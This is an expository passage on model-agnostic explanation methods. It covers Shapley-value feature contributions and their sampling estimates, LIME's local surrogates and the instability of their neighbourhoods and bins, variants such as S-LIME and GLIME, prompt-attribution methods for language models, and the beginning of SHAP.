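Both rows describe the model correctly, although travelling in second class counts against the boy in the first row and is the main reason for his high chance of survival in the second. Most second-class passengers were adults, so being a small child made a large difference among them. Most children travelled in third class, so being in second class made a large difference among children.

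Averaging over orders removes the arbitrary choice, but it also hides why different orders give different contributions. Gosiewska and Biecek therefore prefer to report strong interactions separately. Their extension, iBreakDown, computes the interaction of each pair by the same subtraction as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's derivation but does not split the result between the two features. For the boy, it reports that age and class together raise the prediction by 53.5 points. Gosiewska and Biecek also suggest drawing many random orders and showing how widely each feature's contribution varies, which is more informative than the average alone. For "x1 or x2" with both features at 1, the average contribution of each feature is 1/8, but the plot would show it varying between 0 and 1/4.

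### Four properties and why only one formula has them

The argument for the Shapley value over other ways of dividing the prediction rests on four properties, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko list by name in the 2010 paper:

- Efficiency: the contributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: if two features bring the same change to every coalition that contains neither of them, their contributions are equal.
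- Dummy: a feature that brings no change to any coalition has a contribution of 0.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each contribution is the sum of the contributions under those two.

A random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, so additivity allows an analyst to compute the contributions for each tree and average them, as Molnar notes in *Shapley Values*.

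Shapley proved that only his formula has all of these properties. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* states the theorem with three axioms, the first of which covers both efficiency and dummy. The theorem holds because any value function is a sum of simple ones, one for the interaction I(W) of each group W of features. In the simple value function for W, a coalition is worth I(W) if it contains all of W, and nothing otherwise. Features outside W don't change a coalition's worth, so they get 0 by the dummy property. The features in W are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts by symmetry. These amounts sum to I(W) by efficiency, so each is I(W)/|W|. By additivity, a feature's full contribution is the sum of its shares over all the groups, which is the formula with the equal split.

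Additivity is the least obvious requirement of fairness, and in their 2010 paper Štrumbelj and Kononenko comment only on what the other three, efficiency, symmetry and dummy, mean for an explanation. But those three also allow a rule that divides the prediction minus the average equally among all features that affect any coalition. In the linear model 2·x1 − 3·x2 + 4, at x1 = 1/2 and x2 = 1/3, the prediction equals the average, so this rule would give both features 0. The Shapley value gives them +1 and −1, the same as multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value, because additivity lets the analyst treat the two terms of the model separately.

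The theorem determines how to divide a given Δ, and a different choice of Δ would lead to different contributions with the same four properties. Dividing Δ may also be the wrong aim. *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, an online chapter, points out that players in a game need to split a payoff, whereas people who study a model want to know how the features affect the prediction and don't have to give each feature a separate share. The chapter's example is a random forest's prediction for an eight-year-old boy in first class on the Titanic. The contributions of his fare and his class changed sign depending on the order of the features, because the two features interact. Their Shapley values were small and positive, at 0.014 and 0.025, and the chapter advises caution in interpreting them. His age had a positive contribution in every order, so its value of 0.25 is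 easier to trust.

### Estimating the contributions by sampling

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible. Twenty features form more than a million coalitions, and for each one the analyst has to average over every combination of the unknown values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid both problems by sampling orders and reference instances at the same time. To estimate the contribution of feature i for an instance x, the analyst follows these steps:

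1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Draw a random instance w from the reference data.
3. Build a mixed instance that has x's values for feature i and every feature before it in the order, and w's values for the features after it.
4. Build another mixed instance that differs only in feature i, which now also has w's value.
5. Ask the model for both predictions and subtract the second from the first.
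6. Repeat all this m times and average the differences.

The random order only determines which values come from x and which from w. The model still receives the features in their usual columns. The procedure never retrains the model and works for both numerical and categorical features. If the features are independent, as the 2014 paper assumes, the estimate equals, on average, the Shapley value for the chosen reference distribution.

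In *Shapley Values*, Molnar works through one such sample to estimate the contribution of the cat ban for his €300,000 apartment. The order puts the nearby park and the floor area of 50 square metres before the cat ban, and the floor level after it. The randomly drawn apartment is on the first floor and allows cats. Both mixed apartments therefore have the park and the 50 square metres from the original apartment and the first floor from the random one. Molnar calls such composite instances "Frankenstein's Monster". The model prices the one with the cat ban at €310,000 and the one that allows cats at €320,000, so this sample puts the effect of the ban at −€10,000. The full contribution in Molnar's illustration is −€50,000, so one sample can be far off.

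An exact calculation for the cat ban would need all eight coalitions of the other three features. The empty coalition and the full one each have a weight of 1/4, since the cat ban is first in a quarter of all orders and last in another quarter. The other six coalitions each have a weight of 1/12.

The number of samples needed depends on how much the differences vary. In the "or" example with both features at 1, the first mixed instance for x1 always has x1 = 1, so its prediction is always 1. The second has a prediction of 0 only if w has a 0 for x1, x2 comes after x1 in the order, and w has a 0 for x2. Each of these has a probability of 1/2, so the difference is 1 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise. Its average is the correct contribution, 1/8, and its variance is 1/8 × 7/8, or about 0.11. The standard error after m samples is √(0.11/m), so the analyst needs about 1,100 samples to bring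 it down to 0.01.

For a stricter guarantee, Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the formula

m = z² × σ² / e²

where e is the largest acceptable error, σ² is the variance of a single sample, and z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. When the model's output is a probability, every sample lies between −1 and 1, so the variance is at most 1. In this worst case, an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence takes roughly 65,000 samples per feature, however many features there are. The "or" example would take about 7,000. The largest variance they met in their tests was 0.44, for an artificial chessboard problem.

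Molnar writes that there is no good rule of thumb for the number of samples, but this formula comes close to one, since a short trial run gives an estimate of the variance. The formula relies on the average of many samples being roughly normally distributed, so the trial run should not be too short. With few samples, a feature that matters only in rare combinations may show no variation.

### Two ways to save samples

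The 2014 paper adds two refinements. Adaptive sampling gives more samples to the features whose differences vary most. The analyst first takes a minimum number of samples for every feature to estimate the variances. After that, each new sample goes to the feature whose expected error it will reduce most. For squared error, this is the feature with the largest value of

σᵢ²/mᵢ − σᵢ²/(mᵢ + 1)

where mᵢ is the number of samples it already has. Suppose one feature has a variance of 0.09 and another 0.01. The rule ends up giving the first about three times as many samples as the second, in proportion to their standard deviations. Choosing the best next sample each time also gives the best allocation overall, because each further sample for a feature helps less than the one before.

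Quasi-random sampling replaces independent random draws with a Sobol sequence, a list of points designed to cover the space evenly. Random draws leave gaps and clusters by chance, so the same number of Sobol points usually gives a more accurate average.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested adaptive and quasi-random sampling on every pairing of their data sets and models, training each model on 500 resampled versions of the data. Both refinements reduced the error for a given number of samples. Adaptive sampling helped much more, and the two together worked best.

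### Running times

In the 2010 tests, on a laptop with a 2 GHz processor, Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained eight kinds of model on 23 data sets. They timed how long it took to reach an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence. Data sets with few features took almost no time. Larger ones took less than a minute, apart from a few with boosted naive Bayes models and one with a neural network, where each prediction was slow. The method was too slow for a set of heart-rhythm data with 279 features, where a single explanation of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour. Štrumbelj and Kononenko argue that few people could make sense of hundreds of contributions anyway, but that doesn't help much if a model really uses hundreds of features.

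They also compared the estimates with exact values on small problems. About a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error, and more than ten thousand brought all the estimates very close to the exact values. Models that had learned little needed fewer samples, since their predictions hardly varied.

For their 2014 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured how explanation time grows with the number of features. They used an artificial regression problem with 50 features and an artificial classification problem with 40, added the features step by step, and timed a full explanation of one instance with adaptive sampling. They allowed a 5% chance that a contribution would be off by more than 1% of its size. With a few dozen features, every model could be explained in real time on an ordinary computer with a 2.4 GHz processor. Explanation times differed between models mostly because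 some models take longer to make a single prediction.

### Comparing models through their contributions

Because the method needs only predictions, it can explain different models of the same data in the same terms. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with Monks1, a standard test problem in which the class is 1 if attribute 1 equals attribute 2, or if attribute 5 is 1. They explained two models' predictions for an instance that meets both conditions.

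Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class, gave attribute 5 a large positive contribution and attributes 1 and 2 nothing, because it cannot represent whether two attributes are equal. It still predicted the right class, since attribute 5 was enough by itself. A neural network made a similar prediction, but attributes 1 and 2 also had positive contributions because the network had learned both conditions. Someone who looked only at the predictions would not have noticed the difference. The one-feature-at-a-time method would have given every attribute 0 for the network, because changing any single attribute leaves one of the conditions in place.

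The ideal answer is easy to work out for a model that has learned the rule perfectly. Attributes 1 and 2 each have three possible values and attribute 5 has four. If all combinations are equally likely, the average prediction is 1/2. Attribute 5 alone raises this by 1/2. Attributes 1 and 2 together also raise it by 1/2, though neither changes it alone. The three-way interaction is −1/2, because meeting both conditions is no better than meeting one. Attribute 5 therefore gets 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, and attributes 1 and 2 get 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 each. These contributions add up to 1/2, the difference between the prediction and the average. Attribute 5 gets four times as much as either of the others because it can determine the prediction on its own.

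Another of their examples has redundant features. The class is 1 if A1 is above 0.5, A2 is above 0.7, or A3 is below 0.4. A4 is a copy of A1, and A5 is a copy of A2. In the chosen instance, A1 is 0.96, A2 is 0.72 and A3 is 0.67, so only the first two conditions hold. A neural network and a set of bagged decision trees (trees trained on random resamples of the data) predicted equally well. In both models, A1 and A2 had positive contributions and A3 had a negative one. The network also used the copies, and its contributions were spread over them, while the trees used only one feature from each pair.

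A feature can thus have zero contribution because the model happens to rely on its copy instead. The zero correctly describes the bagged trees, but readers who want to know which measurements matter in the world could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The contributions reflect what a model has learned, even when it is false. In the 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a support vector machine on features unrelated to the class. It overfitted, picking up accidental patterns in the training data, and the contributions showed which features it was using. In another data set, the class depended on whether an odd number of the first three features were 1. Logistic regression cannot learn this pattern, and its contributions were near zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also explained a random forest's prediction that a patient's breast cancer would probably not return. The main factor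 for the prediction was a low number of affected lymph nodes, and the main factor against it was a high proportion of affected nodes among those removed. According to the paper, oncologists found such explanations very useful, but it reports no formal test with them. The 2014 paper includes an experiment on people's understanding, with 122 students.

The contributions can also describe a whole model. For each value of a feature, Štrumbelj and Kononenko average its contributions over all instances with that value. If the features are independent, the orders and coalitions cancel out and the average contribution of the value q is

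ψᵢ(q) = E[f(X with Xᵢ replaced by q)] − E[f(X)]

This is the partial dependence curve, shifted down by the average prediction. In "x1 or x2", the curve for x1 rises from 1/2 to 1, and subtracting 3/4 gives average contributions of −1/4 for x1 = 0 and +1/4 for x1 = 1. The individual contributions of x1 = 1 are 1/8 when x2 is 1 and 3/8 when x2 is 0, which average to 1/4.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko plot these averages for two models of the A1, A2, A3 problem, with irrelevant features in place of the copies. The decision tree's plot for A1 jumps from negative to positive at 0.5, where the condition in the data changes. The neural network's plot is smoother and shows a slight effect for the irrelevant features, which is a sign of overfitting. Because the plots are averages, they can hide interactions, as partial dependence plots can.

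### The line of papers

Statisticians had used the same division for regression models well before anyone applied it to single predictions. They wanted to measure each predictor's importance when the predictors are correlated, which makes individual coefficients unreliable. In 1991 Chevan and Sutherland divided R², the share of the outcome's variance that a regression explains, by averaging over the orders in which predictors can be added, apparently without knowing that they were using the Shapley value. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, reached a similar method from game theory. The payoff in these applications is the model's fit over a whole data set, so each predictor gets one number for all cases. Other researchers used the Shapley value to locate functions in biological and artificial neural networks, and later to select features.

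The 2008 method from Ljubljana considered one feature at a time. Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (2009), in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, extended this to all subsets of features. Unlike the later papers, they handled missing features by retraining the classifier on only the features in each subset. With ten features, one explanation required training about a thousand models. Retraining also required the training data and the learning algorithm, so the method could not explain someone else's finished model.

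The 2010 paper replaced retraining with averaging over the hidden values, proved the link to the Shapley value and introduced sampling. Replacing retraining changed what a contribution means, because a model retrained without feature A1 can learn to use its copy A4 instead, whereas averaging uses only the model that made the prediction. Molnar warns in *Shapley Values* that people still mistake a Shapley value for the change in the prediction if the modeller had left the feature out of training.

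*A General Method for Visualizing and Explaining Black-Box Regression Models* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2011) extended the approach from classification to regression. The 2014 paper covered both cases and added the average contributions and the faster sampling. In a book chapter, Štrumbelj and Kononenko also used the method to construct quasi-nomograms for black-box models. A nomogram is a chart from which people can compute a result by hand. For an additive model, the quasi-nomogram is equivalent to an ordinary nomogram.

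Robnik-Šikonja calls the all-subsets method IME, and his R package offers it alongside EXPLAIN. By 2018 researchers had applied the two methods to breast cancer recurrence, business-to-business sales forecasts, and detecting changes in the patterns of a data stream. EXPLAIN is faster because it needs only one average per feature, and it gives the same contributions as IME for additive models. For other models, it can assign zero contribution to features that matter, as it does for both features in "x1 or x2" when both are true.

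## LIME: a simple model fitted around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), two years before their work on anchors. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method starts from a rule for dividing a prediction among the features, whereas LIME starts from the idea that even a complicated model may behave almost linearly near a single instance. An analyst can therefore fit a linear model there and read its coefficients as the explanation. The linear model is called a surrogate because it imitates the black box, though it only has to do so close to the instance.

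### Fitting the surrogate

The procedure has five steps:

1. The analyst makes many altered copies of the instance, often several thousand.
2. The black box returns a prediction for each copy.
3. The analyst gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the instance.
4. The analyst fits a simple model to these predictions, usually a linear regression with only a few features. Errors on heavily weighted copies count most.
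5. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a minimisation problem:

explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box and x is the instance. G is the family of simple models allowed, such as all linear models, and g is one member of it. The function πₓ gives the weight of each copy. L is the loss, which is large when g imitates f badly near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates, the loss and the weights are

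L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all altered copies. D measures distance, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weights fall as copies get further from the instance. The black box receives each copy as z, an ordinary input, while the surrogate receives it as z′, a list of 1s and 0s recording which parts of the instance the copy has kept. The surrogate can therefore use features that people understand, such as the presence of a word, even if the black box represents words as long lists of numbers.

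For the penalty, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they use the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. When the Lasso's penalty is high enough, every coefficient is zero. As it falls, features enter the model one after another until there are K, and an ordinary weighted regression then sets their final coefficients.

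A small K makes the explanation short but can make it inaccurate. *LIME Pitfalls*, slides from the LMU Munich course, gives an example from credit data. A random forest predicts a probability of 0.143, while a linear surrogate that uses only age, checking account and loan duration predicts 0.283. A more flexible surrogate with all nine features predicts 0.148, but the reader has to interpret nine curves instead of three coefficients.

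Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME identifies the features a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, limiting each model to at most ten words per review so that they knew which words it used. LIME's explanations included over 90% of those words. LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. It took about ten minutes to explain a prediction by Inception, Google's image classifier.

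### Text, images and tables

For text, the analyst makes copies with random words deleted. Molnar's chapter *LIME* uses the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a deep decision tree classifies as spam with a probability of 0.99. Each copy's weight is the share of the comment's seven words that it keeps, counting the smiley as a word.

| Words kept | Probability of spam | Weight |
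|---|---|---|
| For, Song, visit, ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas, Song, visit, my, ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For, visit, my, channel!, ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For, Song, visit, my, channel!, ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas, Song, visit, ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The probability is 0.99 when "channel!" is present and 0.17 when it is missing, so a surrogate that starts at 0.17 and adds 0.82 for "channel!" fits all five rows exactly. For this comment, the software gives "channel!" a weight of 6.18 and the other words it lists a weight of zero. A change in probability cannot be as large as 6.18, so the weight's sign is meaningful but its size is not in percentage points. For a harmless comment about the singer Psy, the listed weights are all zero because deleting words never changes the predicted class.

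Explanations like these can expose a model that scores well for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, which have no such headers, the model's accuracy was only 57.3%.

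Changing single pixels in an image would rarely affect a prediction, so the analyst divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, and turns whole patches grey. Molnar's chapter shows a bowl of bread that Inception labels "bagel" with a probability of 0.77, and LIME marks the patches that raise or lower this probability. The results depend on how the analyst draws the patches. No choice of patches will reveal some kinds of behaviour, such as a model classifying every sepia-toned photograph as "retro".

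In a table, features such as age and income have no obvious "off" state. According to Molnar, LIME instead draws a new value for each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation. By default, the Python software also divides each numerical feature into four ranges, or bins, each containing a quarter of the data. A feature counts as kept if the copy's value falls in the same bin as the original. The explanation therefore applies to a range, such as "income between £20,000 and £30,000", rather than an exact value.

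Other researchers have adapted the method to time series, sound, graphs, heart recordings and three-dimensional point clouds, according to a survey in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026).

### The husky-and-wolf test

In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

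The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Each student first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the model labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed only the patches that mattered most.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
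|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The result became a standard example of what explanations can do, but the test was easy because the flaw was large, visible in the photographs and already known to the experimenters. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

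### How the neighbourhood decides the answer

The weights matter because a model can behave differently close to an instance and further away. The "x1 or x2" model is an example, with four copies when both features are 1 and switching a feature off sets it to 0. The copy with nothing switched off has weight 1, each copy with one feature off has weight r, and the copy with both off has weight r², so a small r gives a small neighbourhood.

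| x1, x2 | Prediction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | r |
| 0, 1 | 1 | r |
| 0, 0 | 0 | r² |

With x1 on, the prediction is always 1. With x1 off, the weighted average prediction is r/(r + r²), or 1/(1 + r). Under these weights x2 is off equally often in both cases, so the coefficient of x1 is just the difference between the two averages:

1 − 1/(1 + r) = r/(1 + r)

By symmetry, x2 has the same coefficient. The surrogate also has an intercept, so it makes its own prediction for the instance. The black box's prediction for the same instance is 1.

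| r | Coefficient of each feature | Surrogate's prediction at 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1/11 | 1.01 |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach zero, which agrees with the flat ceteris paribus curves at this point. A wide neighbourhood gives each feature 1/2, because the copy with both features off then has as much weight as the others. Each surrogate is the best linear fit for its own weights, so the data don't determine which one is right. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's contributions are 1/8 each because they are measured from the average prediction, not from the prediction with both features off. SHAP uses a specific set of weights that makes LIME's coefficients equal to Shapley values.

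Molnar considers the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME for tabular data. The Python software sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and he asks where the 0.75 comes from. In his example with one feature, the slope at 1.6 can be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on the kernel width. The distance measure is also arbitrary, because one unit of age need not be comparable to one unit of income.

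The default neighbourhood is very wide. Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg, who analysed the software mathematically, give the weight of a copy with k features in a different bin as exp(−k/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width. With Molnar's figure for the width, a copy with every feature in a different bin still has a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) puts the 0.75 inside the square root, which would raise this weight to 0.51. With two columns, Molnar's figure makes r about 0.64, so each coefficient in the "or" example would be about 0.39.

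For tabular data, LIME makes the explanation even less local by drawing the copies around the centre of the data instead of around the instance. Molnar calls this problematic but sees one advantage, which is that the copies are more likely to include different predictions, so the surrogate has something to learn from. According to the LMU slides, this sampling can cause features that affect the model's predictions everywhere to hide features that matter only near the instance, even with a small kernel width. One proposed remedy is to find the nearest point that the model puts in another class and draw the copies around that point, which follows the local boundary between the classes more closely.

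LIME also draws each feature separately, so it has the same problem with correlated features as ICE curves.

Molnar advises trying several kernel widths and checking whether the explanations make sense. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a chapter that Molnar supervised, add that an explanation that depends heavily on such settings can hardly be trusted. A variant called OptiLIME searches for a width automatically, balancing accuracy against stability. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists OptiLIME's heavy computation as a drawback. Even with an automatic search, someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for stability.

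### What the coefficients converge to

With enough copies, the sampling randomness averages out and the coefficients settle on fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated these values for linear black boxes, using a slightly simplified version of LIME for tabular data. Each coefficient is proportional to the black box's slope for that feature, so features the black box does not use get a coefficient of zero.

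The proportions differ from feature to feature, though. For the model 10·x1 − 10·x2, which ignores eight other features, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a kernel width of 1. The model is equally steep in x1 and x2, so ranking them by coefficient would mislead a reader. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x2 fell to zero.

Their second paper covers the default software and models that are not linear. When the kernel is wide, the coefficient of feature j approaches

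(average prediction when feature j is in the instance's bin) − (average prediction when it is in any other bin)

The other features range over all their bins in both averages, so the coefficient is close to a comparison of heights on a partial dependence plot, which describes the model as a whole. In the "or" example with r = 1, the averages are 1 and 1/2, so the coefficient is 1/2, as in the table.

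The formula also shows how much the coefficient depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a linear model has a slope of 1 for a feature spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the instance has the value 1. With four bins, the instance falls between 0 and 5, where the average value is 2.5. The averages of the other bins are −7.5, −2.5 and 7.5, with a mean of about −0.83, so the coefficient is about 3.3. With five bins, the instance falls between −2 and 2, where the average is 0, and the other four bins also average 0, so the coefficient is 0 even though the model and the instance are the same. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the effect in an experiment with ten features, where changing from four bins to five brought all the coefficients close to zero.

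In the default software, kernel width has no effect on the coefficients for linear models, so it matters less for them than in the simplified version. Molnar's worry holds for other models. In a model of wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width varied. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels, and consider the default satisfactory, because very narrow ones push all coefficients towards zero. Wide kernels avoid the worst errors but make the explanations much less local.

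Instances that fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ. Crossing the edge of a bin, however, can change the explanation abruptly. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that this may be why Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, cited by Molnar, found that two almost identical instances can get very different explanations.

LIME can also give a feature a large coefficient where the model is flat. In one test, a decision tree's predictions were high in a single small region. An instance far from that region still got a large coefficient for the first feature, because its value for that feature fell in the same bin as the region. Such matches are less common when there are many features.

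Theoretical results are more favorable to LIME for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the limiting values of the coefficients and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that when the black box is smooth, a patch's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. The integrated gradients method adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank reference image to the real one. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies a version of LIME that adds continuous noise instead of switching features off. It proves that this version gives the same result, on average, as SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of the input. These links to gradient methods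 make the coefficients easier to interpret, but only for models whose output changes smoothly.

### Different runs, different explanations

Because the number of copies is limited, a second run on the same instance can give a different explanation. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a random forest trained on breast cancer data, using 1,000 copies each time and asking for the top five features. Only three features appeared consistently.

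S-LIME addresses this problem by using a statistical test to choose the number of copies. Each time the Lasso is about to add a feature, S-LIME tests whether the leading candidate is ahead of the runner-up by more than chance would explain. If not, it draws more copies and starts again. For example, if the test requires a score of 1.64 and 1,000 copies give 0.82, S-LIME increases the number to about 4,000, because the score grows with the square root of the number of copies.

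Zhou and colleagues measured stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. The index is 1 when the two explanations use the same features and 0 when they share none. The table gives the average index over all pairs of 20 runs, for the breast cancer model and for one patient's sepsis prediction from a neural network.

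| Features compared | Cancer, LIME | Cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| top 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| top 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| top 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

The sepsis model has 600 inputs, 25 measurements at each of 24 points in time, which leaves many candidates for the top places. The improvement also requires more computation. S-LIME could use up to 10,000 copies for the cancer model and 100,000 for the sepsis model, compared with LIME's 1,000. The method needs an upper limit because no number of copies will separate two features that matter equally near the instance. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few features may imitate such a network poorly, even if the explanation is stable.

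Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, attribute the instability on images to the copies' weights. They calculate that, at the default kernel width of 0.25, greying out one patch multiplies a copy's weight by about 10⁻⁷. With 20 patches, a typical copy has ten greyed out and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost none of the copies then influence the surrogate, and the regression's penalty on large coefficients pulls all the coefficients towards zero.

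GLIME draws close copies instead of drawing distant ones and then ignoring them. Each feature is off with probability r/(1 + r), and every copy counts equally. In the "or" example, the coefficient of x1 equals this probability, because switching off x1 changes the prediction only when x2 is off too. On 100 images, LIME's top 20 patches had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 between runs, even with more than 2,000 copies. GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 copies.

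This version of GLIME converges to the same coefficients as LIME, so it removes the noise but keeps the neighbourhood. With such a small r, it would reliably give coefficients of practically zero for both features in the "or" example. Another version adds small random changes to the image instead of greying out patches, so it changes the neighbourhood too.

Image explanations can be more stable than this. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) computed ten LIME explanations for each of 100 images and compared how they ranked the ten most important patches. The average agreement was 0.889, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), which explains predictions about sequences of events, LIME became less stable as the sequences got longer. The correlation between length and stability was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for boosted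 trees.

Other methods avoid random copies by using real data. *DLIME* (2019) groups the original data into clusters and fits the surrogate to real instances, so ten runs gave identical explanations. *ITL-LIME* (2025) also borrows real instances from a related data set when data are scarce. In one of its tests on a neural network, the Jaccard index was 0.79 for LIME, 0.97 for S-LIME and 1 for ITL-LIME. But a method without randomness gives the same explanation every time, even if it is inaccurate. Zhou and colleagues point out that using real data requires access to the training data and enough instances near the one in question. Tan and colleagues add that DLIME's surrogate may not be a good local approximation.

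### Parts of a prompt as features

The same idea works for large language models, with parts of the prompt in place of words or patches. Someone who asks a model about a long document may want to know which sentences led to the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes random sets of sentences and records how probable the original answer remains. It then fits a sparse linear surrogate with the Lasso, and each sentence's coefficient is its score. All the shortened documents count equally, as with r = 1 in the "or" example. Most answers depend on only a few sentences, so as few as 32 shortened documents can be enough for a good fit.

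A linear surrogate has trouble when sentences work together or repeat each other. If two sentences state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, the model behaves like "x1 or x2". The linear surrogate gives each sentence 1/2 and is off by 1/4 on every copy. Adding a term for the pair makes the fit exact:

f = x1 + x2 − x1·x2

A prompt with 1,000 parts has almost 500,000 pairs, and far more groups of three or more. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) assume that only a few of these groups matter and find them with techniques from error-correcting codes. Their method handles inputs of about 1,000 parts, while earlier interaction methods handled about 20. On long inputs, it reconstructed the language model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each part a single number.

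SPEX can need tens of thousands of calls to the language model for a single explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the observation that when a large group of parts matters, smaller groups within it usually matter too. It fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on shortened prompts. This surrogate is too complicated to read directly, so the explanation consists of the important interactions extracted from it.

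## SHAP and faster ways to compute Shapley values

LIME's coefficients depend on weights that somebody has to choose. The feature contributions in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method follow from a few stated properties, but estimating them takes many model calls. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) connected the two methods by showing that a regression like LIME's produces Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights. They called the result SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg also wrote a Python package, shap, which soon became widely used.

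In *SHAP*, a chapter of his guide, Molnar concedes that SHAP is a rebranding of Shapley values. But he points out that SHAP made the method popular, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko's papers had not done. SHAP also brought new ways to estimate the values, new plots that summarise them over a data set, and applications to text and images.

### The explanation as a linear model

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a small model of its own:

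g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

Here M is the number of features, and z′ⱼ is 1 if feature j is present and 0 if it is absent. The contribution of feature j is φⱼ, and φ₀ is the expected prediction when every feature is absent. As in LIME, a separate rule turns each pattern of 1s and 0s into an input that the black box accepts. For tabular data, the rule usually fills in absent features with values from the reference data.

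Lundberg and Lee count six earlier methods as having this form. Three of them already used Shapley values: Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, Lipovetsky and Conklin's method for regression, and Quantitative Input Influence, a broader framework that includes a sampling method nearly identical to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's. The other three are LIME and two methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass contributions backwards through the network's layers.

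The shared form alone connects the six methods only weakly, because any method that gives each feature one number and adds the numbers up has it. The methods can still give the same feature different numbers. Lundberg and Lee make the stronger claim that only one choice of numbers has three desirable properties.

### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

- Local accuracy: φ₀ and the contributions sum to the model's prediction for the instance. If φ₀ is the average prediction, this is the efficiency property under another name.
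- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the instance gets a contribution of 0. The usual Shapley properties include nothing like this. Molnar quotes Lundberg's description of it as a "minor book-keeping property" and notes that in practice it matters only for features that are constant.
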